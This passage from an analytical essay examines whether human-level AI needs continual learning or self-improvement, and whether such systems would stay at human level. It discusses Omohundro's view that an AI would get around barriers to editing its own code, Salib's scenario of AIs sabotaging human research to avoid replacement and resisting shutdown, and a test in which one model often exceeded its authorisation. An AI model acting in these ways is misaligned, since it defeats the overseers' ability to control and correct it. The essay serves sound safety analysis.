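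Reynolds also proposes weighting the ten abilities by their importance to human intelligence, but this doesn't help his case. His example weights give memory storage only 7%, so a system with no memory storage could score 93%, compared with 90% under the equal weights he criticises. His memory test supports his case better.

Excluding outside help is also debatable, since people rely on diaries and calendars. Reynolds distinguishes tools that extend an ability from tools that replace a missing one. This distinction may matter for deciding whether a system is intelligent, but much less for deciding whether it is robust. For example, a patient with a penicillin allergy needs the assistant to remember it, whether that information is stored in its weights or in a file.

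Severe amnesia makes it less clear that general intelligence requires lasting memory. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories may still converse and reason well, and few would say they have lost their general intelligence. But they may be unable to live alone, because they can't keep up with changes in their own lives. Lasting memory therefore seems more clearly necessary for staying robust over the years than for being intelligent at a given moment.

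In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models and that it was hard to get humanlike work out of them. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed it was a major bottleneck.

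In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were training skills such as using a web browser or Excel into their models in advance. He argued that this approach would have no future if the companies were close to a system that learned as people do. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) likewise concludes that stronger static models are not enough for AGI.

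Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called continual learning "not as difficult as it seems" in August 2025, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. They disagreed with Patel about how hard the problem is, but that does not settle whether AGI requires solving it. In July 2026 Tablan still described the models behind AI agents as frozen at deployment, although his results show that a memory can partly make up for this.

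*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, gives a more practical reason for doubting the requirement. Once its author has worked out how to get an AI to do something, the problem is solved for good. The user does the learning instead of the system. This works well as long as the task stays the same, but a system that depends on its user to notice and handle every change is not robust AI in Marcus's sense.

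### From learning to self-improvement

Even if a robust system has to keep learning, it doesn't necessarily have to improve itself. Some definitions suggest that it does. One in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) requires an AGI to be able to "improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning". The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* calls for systems that "continually improve after deployment", but it describes adapting to change, accumulating experience and not forgetting. A system can do all of this with the learning method it started with.

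A nurse who learns a new treatment protocol every year uses much the same brain and study habits each time. Wang's definition fits this example because it treats intelligence as a set of principles that stay the same while the system's beliefs and skills change. He says that nobody can meaningfully discuss an AI that improves its own intelligence until someone explains what that would mean. In Chollet's terms, a system can keep adding skills without becoming more intelligent if its efficiency at acquiring them stays constant.

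A constant learning method can also keep up with constant drift. Suppose again that 10% of the relevant facts change each year, and that at the end of each year the system corrects 80% of whatever it has wrong. Let $s$ be the share of facts it has right after these corrections. In the long run, $s$ settles where

$$s = 0.9s + 0.8\,(1 - 0.9s)$$

which gives $s \approx 0.976$. The system stays at about 98% indefinitely without ever getting better at learning.

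The learning can also come from outside the model. If developers fully update a frozen model every six months, it never falls below about 95% at the same rate of drift. The model doesn't redesign anything, and people decide what it learns and when. By Chollet's reasoning, the model is only a skill program, and the learner is the combination of the model, its training process and its developers. That may count against calling the model generally intelligent, but the example shows that robustness over time doesn't require self-improvement.

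### Does an open-ended world require better learning methods?

A learning method that is good enough now may not be good enough later. If half of the facts changed each year instead of a tenth, the system that corrects 80% of its errors would settle at about 89%. It would have to learn faster to get back to 98%. More practice doesn't always help. Training Marcus's copying network on more even numbers would not have fixed it, because it needed a different design.

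Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, develop this into an argument that some systems must rewrite themselves:

1. The real world is open-ended and keeps changing, so it can enter states that neither the system nor its designers have ever seen.
2. Designers therefore can't supply all the necessary knowledge in advance.
3. The system has to work for long periods without help from its designers.
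4. It must therefore build and revise its own program as it goes.

The design starts from a small "seed" of code. The system builds models of its surroundings and of itself, adds components as it learns and removes those that perform badly. It is not allowed to rewrite some parts of itself, above all the part that manages its motivations, because changing that part might let it escape its constraints. A prototype learned to hold a conversation with people in real time by watching others do it.

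Nivel and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. Much of it is closer to learning in use, since a system can build a better model of a conversation without a new way of building models. But they also want the system to be able to "analyze and rewrite its own structure", which can be real self-improvement.

The conclusion depends heavily on the third step. A probe in deep space may have to manage for years without its designers, but the developers of an office assistant can send it a better learning method whenever they have one. Even without its designers, a system might learn a better method from someone else. Most scientists learned statistics and the controlled experiment from books and teachers rather than inventing them, and their brains stayed as they were.

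A system would therefore have to improve itself only if the world changed in ways its learning method couldn't handle and nobody could give it a better method. An ordinary adult would probably fail then too, and Marcus's definition doesn't require robust AI to do better than an ordinary adult.

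## Would a human-level system stay without self-improvement?

A robust system doesn't have to improve itself, but it might do so anyway. People design AI systems, so a system with the full range of human abilities could presumably design them too, including its own successor. So human-level intelligence without self-improvement might be possible but short-lived.

Whether a human-level system would stay without self-improvement depends on whether it could improve itself, whether it would try, and whether people would use it to build better systems. The answers can differ. For example, a system might be able to redesign itself but have no reason to, and people might still use it to build its successor.

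Whether a human-level system could improve itself depends on which humans it matches. The law professor Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, but only a handful can build one that goes beyond the state of the art. A robust AI that knew only what an ordinary adult knows could not do it. But Marcus wants robust AI to learn as well as a bright child does, and every AI researcher was once a pupil who couldn't program. Such a system might learn the skill, although most people never do. It would also need access to its own program or weights, and a great deal of computing power.

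### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) gave the classic argument that machine intelligence would keep rising. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and opened his article with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

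Good's machine is far above human level from the start, so his argument doesn't show that a human-level system would ever get that far. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap with three premises:

- Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
- Extension: soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
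- Amplification: soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" means within decades. Chalmers adds to each premise the condition that there are no defeaters, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have. A defeater could be a nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or a decision to prevent the research.

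The extension premise matters most for whether AI would stop at human level. Chalmers supports it by arguing that if people produced human-level AI by a method they could easily improve, improving the method would take them past human level. Biological reproduction is not such a method. It creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has a similar limit, since a more exact simulation would only match the brain more closely. With machine learning, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and Chalmers expects that this would soon produce a more intelligent system.

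Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks plausible. Chalmers finds two possible objections unlikely: that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, and that human designers can achieve at most human-level intelligence. KataGo shows that human skill is not a ceiling in Go, though one board game is weak evidence about intelligence in general. Going beyond human level does not require self-improvement, because human engineers could do all the work.

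Amplification does need AI systems to design their successors. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, because $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. But returns might diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, the total never gets past about 21%:

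$$1.10 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

In both cases, each generation helps design the next, but only the first case leads to an explosion. In the second, AI improves a little and then stops improving. Chalmers allows that the thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a system could run a thousand times faster and still be human-level in his sense, although it would get far more done. Suppose human-level systems take two years to design computers that are twice as fast, and then run on those computers. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. Physical limits would eventually end the process.

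It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means, so Chalmers restates the argument without any general measure of intelligence. The new version needs one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises along with it. Robustness might be the second kind of ability, but the Go programs suggest it wouldn't rise very reliably. A system that kept getting better at writing AI programs could still have blind spots.

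On this version of the argument, self-improvement could even begin before a system reaches human-level general intelligence. A system with little general intelligence might design better systems if it were good enough at that one task, though Chalmers isn't sure that any such system is possible.

### Self-improvement as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a system that can improve itself will usually have a reason to, whatever its goals are. He calls self-improvement a drive, meaning a tendency that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". He points out that changes to a system's own software or hardware last, so one good change helps the system reach its goals for the rest of its existence.

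The strength of this incentive depends on how long the system has left to run. Suppose a chess robot's only goal is to win games. It wins 60% of them, and it could raise this to 70% by skipping 50 games to work on its program.

| Games it has time for | Wins without the redesign | Wins with the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 35 |
| 350 | 210 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 665 |

The redesign is worthwhile only if the robot has time for more than 350 games. A system with an open-ended goal therefore has good reason to improve itself, while one that has ten minutes to book a flight has almost none. Omohundro also assumes that a system has goals and chooses the actions that will best achieve them. A robust AI in Marcus's sense needn't have goals of its own, so it might never have a reason to redesign itself.

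Omohundro doubts that engineers could stop a system with such a goal from improving itself. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, he predicts that a system denied access to its own code would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. He argues that giving it an aversion to changing its code would not work either, because it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden calculations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that layer instead. He calls preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task" and thinks people should concentrate on making self-improving systems behave well.

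In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorisation, GPT-5.6 Sol often did so, as Omohundro would predict, but GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that developers can counteract the tendency, at least where they know to look for it. The test did not involve self-improvement, so it is only indirect evidence about barriers to it.

Omohundro also mentions that people spend $8 billion a year on improving themselves, and takes this as a sign that self-improvement is a "force of nature". The comparison is weak because courses and self-help books lead to learning in use but don't redesign the brain.

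Omohundro expects that a system would study itself carefully before modifying itself, because a change that accidentally altered its goals would be a disaster by the standards of its present goals. A system that valued books, for example, might turn into one that burned them. Salib thinks the same danger could stop a system from modifying itself at all.

### An AI's problem with its successor

Salib starts from the familiar worry that people may build an AI more capable than themselves and fail to align it, so its goals conflict with theirs. An AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same risk. Salib writes about what AIs would want and fear, but says readers can take these words as metaphors. He claims only that goal-directed systems would act as if they had such motives.

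One might think that an AI could simply give its successor the same goal. Salib's reply uses a factory AI that training has rewarded for making paper clips:

1. During training, the AI earns its rewards by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake.
2. It trains a more capable successor with exactly the same reward.
3. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting.
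4. The successor makes more paper clips but bends no metal, so by the first AI's standards it is a failure, and a powerful rival for the factory's metal.

Researchers have seen the first step happen. They rewarded a program for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and at first there were always more chests than keys. The program learned to collect every key. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

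An AI's reward function is a short piece of code, so the AI can copy it easily. But the values it has actually learned are spread over billions of weights, where neither people nor AIs can yet read them. An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, each copy is a competitor. Salib considers faster hardware a safer option, but getting it might involve something as conspicuous as building a chip factory.

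What an AI would do then depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | It starts improving, stops once it recognises the risk, and resumes when it can align a successor |
| Improve, align, recognise | It improves without stopping |
| Recognise, improve, align | It waits until it can align a successor |
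| Recognise, align, improve | It waits until it can do both |
| Align before either of the others | It improves as soon as it can |

Salib expects AIs to gain the easier abilities first. Recognising the risk seems easiest, since ordinary people can do it, and aligning a more capable system seems hardest, since nobody has managed it. He therefore considers the third row the most likely and predicts that progress will level off at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AIs might be better than people at cooperating to resist self-improvement, for instance by showing one another their code.

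If this is right, human level could be a stopping point for some time. But the argument shows only that self-improvement is risky, and the risk may be worth taking. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal as it is. An improved successor would achieve 200 if it kept the same goal and none if it didn't. Improving is then worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above 50%. If the successor would achieve 1,000 units, a chance above 10% is enough.

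The threat of replacement makes the gamble more attractive. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and suggests that AIs might therefore sabotage human research. But if there is an 80% chance that people will shut the AI down before it achieves anything, staying as it is yields an average of only 20 units instead of 100. Even a successor that would achieve 200 is then worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of keeping the goal.

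Some improvements also carry less risk than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program around a language model, and such edits may alter the model's learned values much less than retraining would. If so, an AI could improve itself to some degree before facing the problem Salib describes.

### Leaving self-improvement out by design

People could also decide that a system should not improve itself. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, presents Yudkowsky's version of this idea. Developers would build a powerful AI from algorithms that people understand and get its power from a very large computer cluster. They would constantly monitor what it was working on and prevent it from modifying itself extensively. This would make several safety problems much simpler, such as ensuring that a system's goals survive its changes to itself.

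A system that does not improve itself forgoes whatever ability it could have gained by doing so, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, a less cautious developer might get ahead. This is one reason MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, does not limit its work to such systems.

A human-level system could improve itself even if its developers intended to leave self-improvement out. People can't rewrite the part of the brain that does arithmetic, so they invented calculators. An AI that couldn't change its own weights might likewise build an external tool that reasoned in a way better suited to the task. Developers would have to watch for this constantly, and they might miss some cases.

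A commenter on the entry doubts that self-modification is a separate problem. AI researchers already use powerful software tools, which will gradually take over more of the work, and the commenter sees no meaningful difference between this and AI modifying itself. If an AI designs a successor that nobody asked for, people have already lost control of it. The commenter thinks competition would soon defeat a ban on self-improvement, because the ban would be just another agreement to use inefficient AI.

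A reply defends the distinction on the grounds that people still understand the algorithm when a neural network in training is described as "improving itself". AI might design algorithms that nobody understands, and known monitoring methods might not work on them. This seems a fair reason to treat AI-designed algorithms differently, but it doesn't answer the point about competition. The proposal shows that a human-level system without self-improvement is possible as long as its developers want it to stay that way and keep checking.

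### Improvement outside any single system

The commenter's picture of improving tools resembles the one in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler describes AI as a set of services, such as translation or engineering design, which people and machines produce through research and development. These services would include the development of new ones. As AI takes over more of the research, AI technology improves faster, and the improvement can become recursive without any one agent improving itself. Drexler thinks the usual debate wrongly imagines AI as a single mind that rewrites itself.

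On this account, self-modifying agents "lose their instrumental value" even as they become easier to build, because by the time anyone could make one, very capable services would already be able to do the same jobs.

Drexler's account partly fits what has happened since. Most AI agents run with frozen weights, and improvement happens at the companies that train them. But companies have built general-purpose agents that work on long tasks, so the services have not stayed as separate as his account suggests.

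On his account, whether a system improves itself also depends on where one draws its boundary. A laboratory might have three programs, one that proposes training methods, one that writes the code, and one that tests the results. None of them changes itself, but if they produce better versions of all three, the laboratory as a whole is improving itself, and each program has helped to design its own successor.

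So one system can stay at human level while AI in general moves beyond it. A hospital could run the same human-level assistant for ten years, updating its facts but not its design, while the developer used copies of that assistant to build a better system.

Developers have strong reasons to pursue self-improvement. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, describe it as a goal that currently excites the field. They consider it dangerous and possibly slow to achieve, and propose that people and AI do AI research together, from the first ideas to the experiments. They expect this to be safer and to speed up the research. Keeping people involved would therefore not keep AI at human level, and they don't want it to, since their goal is superintelligence for both people and AI.

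AI systems already do some of this research. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but this figure doesn't measure how much faster AI is improving.

Pace can lag far behind the share of work that AI does. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI then does 46 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 54 days remain, so the project goes 1.85 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share $a$ of the work in no time, the speed-up is

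$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

A laboratory would have to automate 90% of its work to go ten times as fast. In practice, agents also take time, people have to check their results, and training runs have to finish. AI could therefore do a much larger share of research while the pace rises only modestly. However, cheap automated work might allow experiments that nobody would otherwise have paid for, which the formula leaves out.

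Salib's argument gives little assurance that a human-level system would stay at that level. He wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 could readily explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, but that it did not seem very good at machine learning research. Later models are much better at research and do it when their developers ask, though this doesn't show what they would do if the choice were their own. Salib also concedes that people could exceed human-level AI without any AI improving itself, perhaps by running millions of human-level copies that work together.

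### Robustness to changes in ability

A rise in ability can also undermine whatever made a system safe. Scott Garrabrant's post *Robustness to Scale* asks whether a plan for safe AI would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the system became more or less capable. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, safety is the target and the system's level of ability is the modifier. Garrabrant distinguishes three cases:

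- Scaling up. The plan must not rely on the system being too weak to get around it. For example, developers might add restrictions so that the easiest way to do a task is also a harmless one, and a more capable system might find a way past them. One check is to ask what would happen if the system pursued its objective as far as possible.
- Scaling down. The plan must not rely on the system being very capable. A system might do only what it predicts that people would approve of, which works if the predictions are accurate. If it bases predictions on other predictions, small errors multiply, and it may end up pursuing something almost random.
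- Relative scale. The plan must not rely on two parts of the system being equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

The plan has to work at only one level of ability if the system is fixed, but if the system improves itself, the plan has to work at every level it passes through and for every combination of improved and unimproved parts. The Go program KataGo shows how badly an imbalance can turn out, since it stayed frozen while researchers trained an adversary to exploit it.

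A system's ability can still rise when its weights are frozen. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that changing only the harness can raise it considerably. A safety test run with the weaker harness therefore might not hold for the stronger one. Garrabrant accepts that people may have to depend on systems that are not very robust to scale, and advises them not to push such systems too far.

### Can a system certify its successor?

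Before adopting a redesign, a cautious system might want proof that the new version is still generally intelligent. Majumdar claims that no such proof procedure can exist. The theorem is about a certifier, a program that reads the code of any agent and always answers correctly whether that agent is an AGI. Majumdar applies Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, which rests on reasoning like this:

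1. Suppose a perfect certifier exists.
2. Take any program and build an agent that runs it first. If the program finishes, the agent goes on to behave like a known AGI. If the program never finishes, the agent never does anything.
3. The agent is then an AGI if and only if the program finishes.
4. The certifier could therefore tell, for every program, whether it would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so there is no perfect certifier.

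The proof depends on agents that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within fixed limits on time and computing power. If the number of tasks is also finite, a certifier can run the agent on all of them and count its successes. A thousand tasks of ten minutes each would take about a week. The proof therefore doesn't seem to cover the limited agents it is meant to describe. A complete check would still be hopeless in practice, because nobody could list every task that an adult might face.

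Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it relies on a system certifying its own generality. Even if the theorem is sound, this conclusion rules out very little self-improvement. The theorem excludes any computable procedure that is right about every possible agent, but it allows one that is right about some agents and gives no answer for the rest. The same limit applies when humans run the procedure, and human developers have improved AI for decades without a certificate of generality.

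A system can instead do what developers do and test each new version. Majumdar accepts that an agent may improve its performance on tasks that it has observed. Suppose the old version succeeds on 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and the new version on 900 of another 1,000. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

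or 1.6 points. The difference is more than six times as large, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The new version is almost certainly better at tasks of this kind, and the system can adopt it without proving anything about all possible tasks.

Tests like these are much less informative about rare failures. If a new version passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A weakness that shows up in one task out of a million would go undetected in 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. If each of ten successive redesigns added one such weakness, and the system ran 1,000 fresh tests after each, there would be about a 95% chance that it would detect none of them.

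A self-improving system could therefore become more capable at every step, and have good evidence of it, while also accumulating weaknesses for an attacker to find. Training an adversary against each new version would expose some of these weaknesses, but Tseng and colleagues' Go program remained vulnerable to a newly trained adversary after repeated rounds of this.
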